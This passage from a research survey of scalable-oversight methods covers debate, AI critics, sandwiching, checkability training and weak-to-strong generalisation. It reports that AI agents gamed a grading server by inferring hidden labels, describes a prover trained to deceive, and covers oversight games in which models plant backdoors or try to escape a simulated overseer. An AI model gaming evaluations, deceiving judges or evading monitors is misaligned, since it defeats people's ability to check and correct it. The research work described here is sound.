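A labeller needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one task in the staged procedure. The project used about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons, and Wu and colleagues calculated that the same labour would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 whole books. The staged procedure saved labour only in training. To evaluate the finished summaries, two people still had to read each of the 40 test books, which at those rates took more than 1,000 hours.

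### Errors carried upward

Summaries of whole books received lower ratings than the summaries at any single stage. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, one character asks for another's hand, and the model, which had only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance.

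Feedback on the higher-level summaries could not correct such a mistake, because labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Once a passage summary mentioned a proposal, a section summary that repeated it would count as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge every summary against the book and use the lower-level summaries only as an aid. They chose the simpler method because their models could read little text at once, and because the alternative would have complicated their software and made the labellers' work harder.

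Labellers also agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so the quality of the feedback fell at higher levels. The toy model describes this kind of error growth, although the researchers did not measure its rate.

Feedback from the higher levels brought no clear benefit. A model trained only on the first section of each book and the passages within it did about as well as one trained on every level. This suggests that skill learned at the lower levels carries over to the rest of the book, which would reduce the human feedback needed for oversight. But when the researchers continued training the large model on every level, it became noticeably worse. They had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug.

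Some of the weaknesses came from dividing the book into parts. A detail in a mystery novel may become important only at the end, after it has been left out of the summaries. Resentment between two characters may build through hints that are each too small to include. The model often confused characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

A small experiment suggests that dividing the task better would help. The researchers added a question about the story to the model's instructions at every stage, so that each summary kept information relevant to the question. They judged that the final summaries contained correct answers to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. However, the model has to process the whole book again for every question.

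### What the trial tested

The project showed that people can train a model on a long task by judging its work on parts of the task, using the model's earlier output as a guide. It also gave the first large-scale evidence about how errors pass between levels. It left several parts of the 2018 proposal untested.

The program always divided the book in the same way, so nobody had to decide which aspects of the result to judge or notice if one was missing. The assistants also all did the same job. In the fantasy-novel example, different assistants report on a finished book, and the author agent does not depend on their reports. In the book project, the lower summaries were both the labellers' aid and the model's only source material, so the labellers had no independent way to catch its errors.

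People can also judge a book summary without help if they have 12 hours to read the book. This made the task a good test, since the researchers could check the results, but Leike and colleagues designed the method for tasks that people cannot judge without help.

No later experiment appears to have run the full recursion, in which several generations of agents each help people train the next. Most later work has studied a single level of assistance, such as a model that criticises another model's answer.

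### Flaws that nobody can locate

The recursion assumes that an assistant who knows something is wrong can help the person see it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), described cases where this fails. They tested debate with people playing both the AI systems and the judge, mostly on physics questions. Each debater broke an argument into smaller claims, and the debate then moved to a disputed one. Barnes and Christiano blocked several dishonest tactics, such as evasion and ambiguity, but not what they called obfuscated arguments.

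An obfuscated argument has many steps and a wrong conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can make the same reply to a long, correct argument, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two cases apart.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller primes, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has such factors picks a number X and claims both that no factor is smaller than X and that no factor is larger than X. At least one claim must be false, but an honest debater can't reliably say which. Doing so for any X would let them narrow down the factors, and nobody knows how to do that.

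Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. The arguments about physics were harder to deal with. A dishonest debater builds one by repeatedly picking a related claim that would probably be true if their answer were right but has about a 50 percent chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and ten such claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 1,000. The debater can then use the false ones to support the wrong answer without knowing which they are.

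Checking steps at random rarely finds a single flaw in a long argument. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 has a 2 percent chance of finding it. If 100 are wrong, the judge has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or if it would remain correct unless it had many flaws. A judge could reject every long argument that depends on all its steps, but would then reject many correct ones, as the judges in Ought's 2020 experiment rejected more than half of the true claims.

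Barnes and Christiano saw the problem as a possible limit on both amplification and debate. It plausibly applies to recursive reward modelling too, since that is a form of amplification. An assistant that has learned from thousands of business plans might recognise a bad one immediately but have no argument that the user could follow. The user would then have to trust the assistant's intuition or ignore it.

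### Replies to the problem

Later replies have mostly been mathematical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains doubly-efficient debate, a method that treats human judgement as an oracle. An oracle is a source that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. One AI system writes out every step of its work, its opponent points to a step it considers wrong, and a person checks only that step. The honest system needs little more computation than the task requires, even if its opponent uses far more.

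This works if people can judge every step. But an AI system may solve a problem in 1,000 steps that no person could judge, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to explain. The full explanation would have a million steps. Recursion could reduce this to 2,000 if the system's opponent knows which step is wrong, because the system could write out its 1,000 steps and then explain only the disputed one. If the opponent doesn't know, it may have to examine the explanations of all 1,000 steps, which brings the total back to about a million.

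One suggested remedy is to let the opponent pose related problems to which it already knows the answers. In the RSA-2048 example, the opponent could multiply two large primes it chose and ask the dishonest debater which side of X the factors lie on. Repeated failures would show that the debater had no basis for its original claims. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* presents this as a solution that works for some problems but not others.

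*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the two systems different roles. The prover divides a problem into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true, so the estimator can express doubt without naming the false claim. The method avoids obfuscated arguments if the problem divides stably enough, meaning roughly that small errors in these probabilities do not change the overall answer much. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol, with a worst-case guarantee, based on a stronger standard in which a debater's best strategy does not depend on what its opponent does.

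These guarantees apply to formally defined games and don't establish which real tasks can be divided stably. Summarising a novel may not be one of them, because misreading a single request for a dance can add a marriage proposal that isn't in the book.

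## AI critics that help people judge

The simplest assistant in recursive reward modelling is a critique model, or critic, which points out flaws in another model's answer. A person reads the answer and the critique, then decides how good the answer is. The method relies on flaws being easier to check than to find. For example, someone reading a story summary may not notice that it leaves out an important character, but can quickly confirm the omission after reading the critique.

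### Finding more flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested critics in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. It learned both tasks by imitating human examples. In one case, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting was a video game.

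Labellers then tried to find as many flaws as they could in summaries written by the model or by people. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. Those with help found about 50 percent more flaws and took only a little longer. They found flaws in 78 percent of the model's own summaries, compared with 54 percent for those working alone, and rated the summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average instead of 5.6. The number of minor flaws found rose the most, but the number of serious ones also rose.

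Labellers edited only 15 percent of the model's critiques they used, so they might have been accepting them without checking. The researchers therefore included summaries that people had written to be misleading, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with the model's help and 27 percent without it. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71 percent of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73 percent for labellers working alone.

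### Detecting a flaw and describing it

A critic can only help with flaws that it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues had also trained their model to estimate the probability that a summary contained a flaw, so they could compare what it detected with what its critiques mentioned. The model wrote two summaries, and the researchers chose the better one in two different ways:

- They picked the summary that the model thought less likely to contain a flaw.
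- They had the model criticise both summaries, asked a person how valid and serious each critique was, and picked the summary with the less serious flaw.

If a model's own estimates lead to better choices than its critiques do, the model is detecting problems that the critiques leave out. Saunders and colleagues found this gap between estimates and critiques for summaries, and it was no smaller in larger models. They also found it for a logic puzzle, but critiques led to better choices than estimates did on addition problems and reading comprehension.

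The gap does not prove that the model found a specific flaw and failed to report it. The researchers suggested that a model might recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries are often poor. The model could then give a useful estimate without having a particular flaw to describe.

Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But summarisation is an easier test than code. People could judge a summary without help in about ten minutes, which left little room for improvement.

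### Bugs planted on purpose

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. They used RLHF, which requires people to compare critiques. Such comparisons are difficult when nobody knows what is wrong with the code, so the researchers paid contractors to plant bugs:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
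2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug they should mention.
4. The rankings become training data for the critic's reward model.

Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when the code had a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

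In one of the paper's examples, a function should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's location began with that name, so a file in "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT pointed out the weakness but also exaggerated less important problems in the same code.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they did not know some of the software libraries. ChatGPT also beat the contractors when asked for critiques. By a rough estimate, ChatGPT would have needed 30 times as much pretraining computation to match CriticGPT's detection rate without the special training.

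In the researchers' tests, planted bugs were more serious and harder to find than the mistakes that models made naturally, and CriticGPT learned to overlook some kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. On natural bugs, contractors still preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

The code experiments also give some evidence against the idea that a model's critiques lag behind what it can detect. The researchers trained separate models to classify code as altered or unaltered. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54 percent of the time.

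### Invented bugs

Critics also reported bugs that did not exist, and did so much more often than people. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of comments

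Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 2.0, and another has four comments and a score of 1.6. Each critique's total is its score plus λ for every comment. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 2.0, so the critique with two comments ranks higher. If λ is 0.3, the totals are 2.6 and 2.8, so the one with four comments ranks higher. The researchers did not know which value of λ would produce the best training data for an assistant.

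A person can also filter the critic's comments. In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques covered serious problems about as well as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They still contained more of these than critiques by people working alone. Contractors preferred the edited critiques to human ones 60 percent of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's alone.

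### Why finding more bugs need not improve verdicts

Reward modelling depends on judgements of which answer is better, so a list of bugs is useful only if it improves those judgements. McAleese and colleagues tested this with pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, where one solution passed the official tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions did little to help them choose correctly.

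Leike (2024), who had worked on the project, said in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people did slightly better on average with the critic. The difference was not statistically significant, and he said it "might all be noise".

McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic had too little computation to find these bugs. They had sampled many solutions to get some that passed, but the critic wrote only one critique of each solution.

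False alarms can also cancel the benefit of finding more bugs. Suppose the judge cannot check the critic's claims and simply picks the solution with no reported bug, guessing when both solutions or neither have one. If the critic reports a bug in a share h of faulty solutions and a share f of correct ones, the judge picks the correct solution with probability

½ + (h − f) / 2

If half the solutions are faulty and the judge always follows the critic, a critic that reports bugs in 60 percent of faulty solutions (h = 0.6) and 40 percent of correct ones (f = 0.4) makes the judge right 60 percent of the time. If the critic makes more claims, h might rise to 0.8 and f to 0.6, but the judge would still be right only 60 percent of the time. A judge who can recognise false alarms would do better, which is why critiques have to be easy to check.

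A critic can also point out a real flaw that is irrelevant to the verdict. For example, correct programs can be untidy, and a critic that complains about both solutions does not help anyone choose between them. Saunders and colleagues showed that labellers gave lower ratings when they had a critic's help, but did not measure whether they became better at choosing between summaries. The researchers had first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with.

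Critics did change people's verdicts in another of OpenAI's tests. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. McAleese and colleagues also had no independent check on whether the new ratings were more accurate.

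### Sandwiching

To test whether help improves people's verdicts, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a general way to set this up, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and experts check the results only at the end. For example, people without medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model that has learned from both research and misinformation, and doctors would then assess the advice.

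Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, using tests with known answers in place of experts. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant while answering multiple-choice questions. One group answered exam questions, many of which required specialised knowledge. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of around 5,000 words, though reading a story of that length normally takes 15 to 30 minutes.

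| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. Participants learned to trust its facts more than its long chains of reasoning. On exam questions, they asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation in between, so that one answer would not influence the next. On story questions, they asked for quotations they could find in the text.

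With the model's help, people went from slightly underconfident to overconfident on the exam questions. Their confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent, while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75 percent. When the combined vote showed 99 percent confidence, it was right on only 81 percent of exam questions. Some participants accepted plausible false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

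Each group had only five people. The researchers excluded one person from each because that person did much better than the others without help and beat the model. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which strategies worked. People supervising a model on questions nobody can answer would not have this feedback.

Leike pointed out that sandwiching will stop working when developers can no longer hire anyone with better judgement than the people in the experiment. He suggested deliberately adding flaws to answers instead, because the flawed version is probably worse than the original even if nobody knows how good the original is.

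### Checkability training

Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary. They first trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

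The researchers' remedy, checkability training, has three roles. An honest prover tries to write correct solutions that look correct, and a sneaky prover tries to write wrong solutions that look correct. A much smaller model, the verifier, tries to tell correct from incorrect. One network plays both provers, with different instructions for each role. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. It trains on solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
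2. Reinforcement learning trains the provers on a reward that depends on both the verifier's score and whether the solution is correct.

Let v be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. In the version that worked best, either prover gets a reward of −1 for any solution with v at or below zero. Above zero, the honest prover gets v for a correct solution and −v for a wrong one, and the sneaky prover gets the opposite. If v is 0.8, for example, the honest prover gets −0.8 for a wrong solution. It gets −1, which is even lower, for a correct solution that is less convincing than average, so it has to be both correct and convincing to get a positive reward.

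Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. People became faster and more accurate at checking the honest prover's solutions, although the provers had trained only against a small model. By the end, these solutions were as easy for people to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But the model trained only for correctness still solved more problems, a difference that Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax. Leike thought it had been a mistake to make the model do all its thinking in the solution that the verifier had to check. He suggested letting it work out the answer first and then write a clear solution, which the team had not tried.

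The method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people. Contractors became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, though this result comes from a pilot study with some design flaws. The researchers suggested using such a model to write flawed answers for training critics.

A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computation worked well, but training became unstable with one ten times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to read. The training also relied on problems with known answers, and many tasks that need better oversight have none.

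### Debate

Debate rewards whichever of two AI systems convinces the judge. Each debater can respond to the other, so it has a reason to expose its opponent's mistakes, whereas the provers in checkability training never respond to each other. Kirchner and colleagues summarise the main experiments, which had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people did not make judges with limited time more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues trained models only to be persuasive, and debates between these models helped both human and model judges find the right answer. Most of these experiments used questions about a story, so debaters could support their claims with verified quotations. Arguments about mathematics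 or economic policy are harder to check this way.

Judges may also reward persuasion instead of truth. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters in text conversations about British policy. The AI systems changed people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54, and the AI advantage over debaters who had received coaching disappeared when the systems had to write at human speed and length. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. The study did not test debate itself, because no opposing speaker was there to challenge false claims. But the results suggest that a debate judge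 would depend heavily on the opponent to expose falsehoods, and that limits on length and speed might help.

### When people cannot judge the critique

Some critiques are too hard for a person to check. For code, developers can instead measure whether a critique leads to a better program. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained critics to write feedback that helped another model correct its code, without anyone having to judge the critiques. Repeated rounds of criticism and revision improved pass rates by a relative 106.1 percent at most, which would raise a pass rate of 10 percent to about 20.6 percent. Training critics on whether the corrected code works discourages them from inventing bugs, but it requires a reliable way to test that code.

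Recursive self-critiquing keeps a person as the judge. If an answer is too hard to evaluate, a model criticises it, then criticises the critique, and so on until the person can judge the result. The method assumes that each step is easier to judge than the one before. Early experiments with people and AI models have been promising, but there is also evidence against this assumption. In the summary experiments by Saunders and colleagues, labellers agreed about 75 percent of the time when they compared critiques, no more often than when they compared summaries. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often disagreed about which critique of a program was better unless they knew about a specific bug.

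People can also give a partial judgement. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) considered questions that cross several fields, so that no single expert knows the answer. A heart specialist may not be able to diagnose a patient but can say that the problem is not heart disease. If a question has K options and experts rule out one wrong option at random, a model's accuracy A can be estimated from q, the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option:

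A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the option an expert ruled out 90 percent of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70 percent. At that accuracy, researchers need almost four times as many of these partial judgements as full answers to get an equally precise estimate. The method also depends on experts ruling out only wrong options.

### Use in production

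In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of leading AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's work on critics is a partial counterexample. McAleese and colleagues recruited contractors from the group that trained ChatGPT, and CriticGPT reviewed a large part of ChatGPT's real training data, although the paper describes experiments rather than routine use. The researchers wrote that an ideal test would compare models trained by contractors with and without a critic's help, but they considered this too expensive. They warned that critics might introduce consistent biases into the labels and so make the trained model worse.

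AI companies use models to judge other models' work. Leike said in 2024 that developers used them to act as reward models, give feedback based on written principles, and monitor systems after release. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, as saying that the company's development process relies partly on automatic reviews, with people stepping in only for exceptions. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff had little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output.

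The claim by Bodkin and colleagues is therefore plausible for methods that help a person reach a verdict, but too strong if it covers every use of AI to review AI. Saunders and McAleese designed their critics for people who still read the answers, whereas in the accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI, automatic review largely replaces human reading. Companies may also use methods they have not published.

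## Supervisors weaker than the system they train

Critics, decomposition and debate are meant to strengthen human judgement. Another approach leaves that judgement as it is and relies on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than the supervisor.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argued that a weaker supervisor could train a stronger model because a pretrained model already knows much of what it needs. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to show the model which task to do, and a few wrong labels may not matter. But training pushes the model to match every label, including the wrong ones, so it might learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

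### A small model in the person's place

To test this with people, researchers would need tasks on which a model is far more capable than its human supervisors, and they would also need to know the right answers. Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used a small language model as the supervisor instead:

1. They train a small model on correct labels for a task. This is the weak supervisor.
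2. The weak supervisor labels new examples and gets some of them wrong. A large pretrained model, the student, trains on these labels.
3. A second copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do at its best.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

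If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student reaches 70 percent, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half the gap. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. Because the measure is relative to the size of the gap, a student that reaches 91 percent with a supervisor at 90 and a ceiling of 92 also scores 0.5.

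The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

### Good results on benchmarks, poor ones on reward modelling

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every test, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
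| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | Reinforcing the student's own confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | Training a series of models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%; almost never over 20% | Extra pretraining on the answers to be compared |

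On the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that strengthened the student's confident predictions even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. They also had the smallest model label data for a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for the next. This helped in chess but made little difference on the language benchmarks and none in reward modelling. Recursive reward modelling also relies on moving up in small steps.

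The reward-modelling test used the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. If the supervisor scored 60 percent and the ceiling was 80 percent, recovering 10 percent of the gap would bring the student to only 62 percent. Extra pretraining on the answers, without the human choices between them, raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

Leike, a co-author, said in his 2024 talk that the result was some evidence that RLHF will not scale. Human labellers will eventually be weak supervisors too, and if the same pattern holds, the models they train will use much less of their ability than they could. He added that he was reasoning by analogy and that people were not yet weak supervisors, since they could usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

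Burns and colleagues also measured only the reward model's accuracy. They did not train a policy on it, so they did not find out whether a weakly supervised reward model would remain reliable during reinforcement learning or how quickly a policy would begin to exploit its errors.

### People make different mistakes from small models

How far a student can outperform its supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. As with human comparisons, random errors cancel out with enough data, but the student can learn errors that follow a simple rule. When Burns and colleagues made sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of error, the students' results varied widely.

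In an extreme test, each question included a sentence giving the weak supervisor's answer, so the student could simply copy it. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent. With the extra term for confident answers, it fell from around 80 percent to about 5 percent.

Large language models learn from human writing and may predict human mistakes very well. In the main experiments, students had trouble imitating the small models' errors, and larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students did. The published results could therefore be too optimistic, because a highly capable model trained on human labels might instead learn to say what a person would say, even when it could give a better answer.

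These results could also be too optimistic because the student may have seen people solve similar problems in its pretraining text, which would not contain answers to problems that people can't solve. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with an image experiment, in which the student had learned from pictures without any labels. Its supervisor, the older network AlexNet, was 56.6 percent accurate. The student reached 64.2 percent against a ceiling of 74.9 percent, recovering 41.5 percent of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

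Training for too long can also make the student less accurate. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. This resembles overoptimisation, and developers need correct labels to find the best time to stop. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error, which likewise imply that the student should not train too long. They also imply that the supervisor must be both accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. People may not be well calibrated, since participants in the sandwiching experiments became overconfident when a model helped them.

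### Nine agents look for a better method

A program can compute the performance gap recovered, so AI agents can search for ways to increase it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises an April 2026 experiment of this kind, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes it in full.

The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chat answers, which is what a reward model learns to do. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap.

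Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. Each proposed its own ideas, wrote code, trained models and sent predictions to a server that scored them. The agents shared results and code with each other. After five days, or 800 combined hours of work, they had reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. In a run without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, but they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers did.

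One successful method relied on the principle that a verdict should not depend on the order of the answers. If the student gives answer A an 80 percent chance of being better when A comes first, it should give A the same chance when A comes second. The method, which requires no correct labels, adjusted the student until its verdicts were confident and consistent, and it scored 0.93. Another method, which scored 0.78, estimated where the supervisor was likely to be wrong and relied more on the student's own verdicts there.

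The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, which were to judge whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, where the human baseline was about half as high. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in code, where it depended on predictions that the untrained student made badly.

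A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it was the one that had scored 0.78, so the trial does not show how the best method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspected that their way of getting Sonnet 4's own opinion of each pair of answers was too simple. They also noted that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

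### What a known answer hides

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with learning from a weak supervisor:

- In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and had the student choose it.
- In programming, agents ran the code on tests to see whether it worked.
- Some agents trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting values, and kept whichever scored best.
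- Some worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

The last trick works even if each label barely affects the score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the supervisor scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent. Correcting one answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and the PGR by 0.005, which is enough to reveal the label.

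Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

The agents benefited from the known answers even when they did not cheat. They had no direct access to the correct labels, but the server used the labels to grade every attempt, and the agents used the grades to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that their test data had in effect become validation data, which researchers use to choose between methods. The results on mathematics and code are therefore better evidence that the agents found something generally useful than the 0.97 is.

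People who supervise a system more capable than they are have neither the correct labels nor the ceiling. They could still try the agents' methods, but they could not compute how much of the gap each one recovers. The April study shows that agents can do research quickly when a program can grade the result. Anthropic said it had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are not as neat.

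### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

A supervisor also has to cope with systems that try to avoid oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using games between language models in which a Guard model acts as the overseer and a Houdini model tries to defeat it.

They measured general ability by a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. Each model also received two ratings for every game, one for playing the Guard and one for playing the Houdini, based on how often it won in each role. If E_G and E_H are the two players' ratings in the game, the Guard wins with probability

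P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9 percent of the time. The researchers then fitted lines to show how ratings in each game rose with general ability. They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
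|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret opponent among the players through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is hardly better than those for the other games, since a judge would be right half the time by guessing. All the rates fall further as the gap between supervisor and system widens.

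These estimates already allow for supervision in several steps, in which each Guard helps to align a slightly stronger model that becomes the next Guard. Suppose a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability is an even match for it in the game, and one point of general ability adds one point in either role. Aligning that Houdini in a single step then succeeds 50 percent of the time. With an intermediate model halfway, each Guard has a 200-point advantage and wins 76 percent of the time, so both steps succeed 58 percent of the time. With three steps, each succeeds 82 percent of the time, but all three succeed only 56 percent of the time because the extra step adds another chance to fail.

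The calculation assumes the steps are independent, although a mistake at one step could make the next more likely to fail. The researchers tested only single-step games and prompted the models to be deceptive, and a system trained to deceive may behave differently. The estimates also come from fitted lines. In the actual Backdoor Code games, even the strongest Houdinis did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest Guards, which makes the estimated success rate of 10 percent seem pessimistic.

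In the games Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped the Guard but not the Houdini. In Backdoor Code, it helped the Houdini more, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to detect. Engels and colleagues concluded that designers should look for forms of oversight in which ability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

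### Aligning an automated researcher first

Burns and colleagues saw weak-to-strong generalisation as one part of a larger plan by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then also at OpenAI. Developers would use RLHF, scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation or whatever worked best to align a model just capable enough to do alignment research. After testing the model with the best available methods, they would run it on a large amount of computing power to work out how to align its successors, rather than trying to align a vastly superhuman system themselves.

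Leike argued that this first system would need to be only slightly more capable than people, and aligned well enough for them to trust its research. He also thought alignment research was easier to evaluate than to produce, so people could train it by judging its work, with help from AI assistants.

The plan depends on several assumptions, which Burns and colleagues listed without claiming they were true. Progress must be gradual enough for developers to use moderately superhuman models before much stronger ones arrive. The model must already represent something like honesty in a form that training can draw out, and what training draws out must survive further optimisation. They also assumed that a pretrained model would be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals of its own, and so would not already be deceptive.

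### Whether full effort rules out deception

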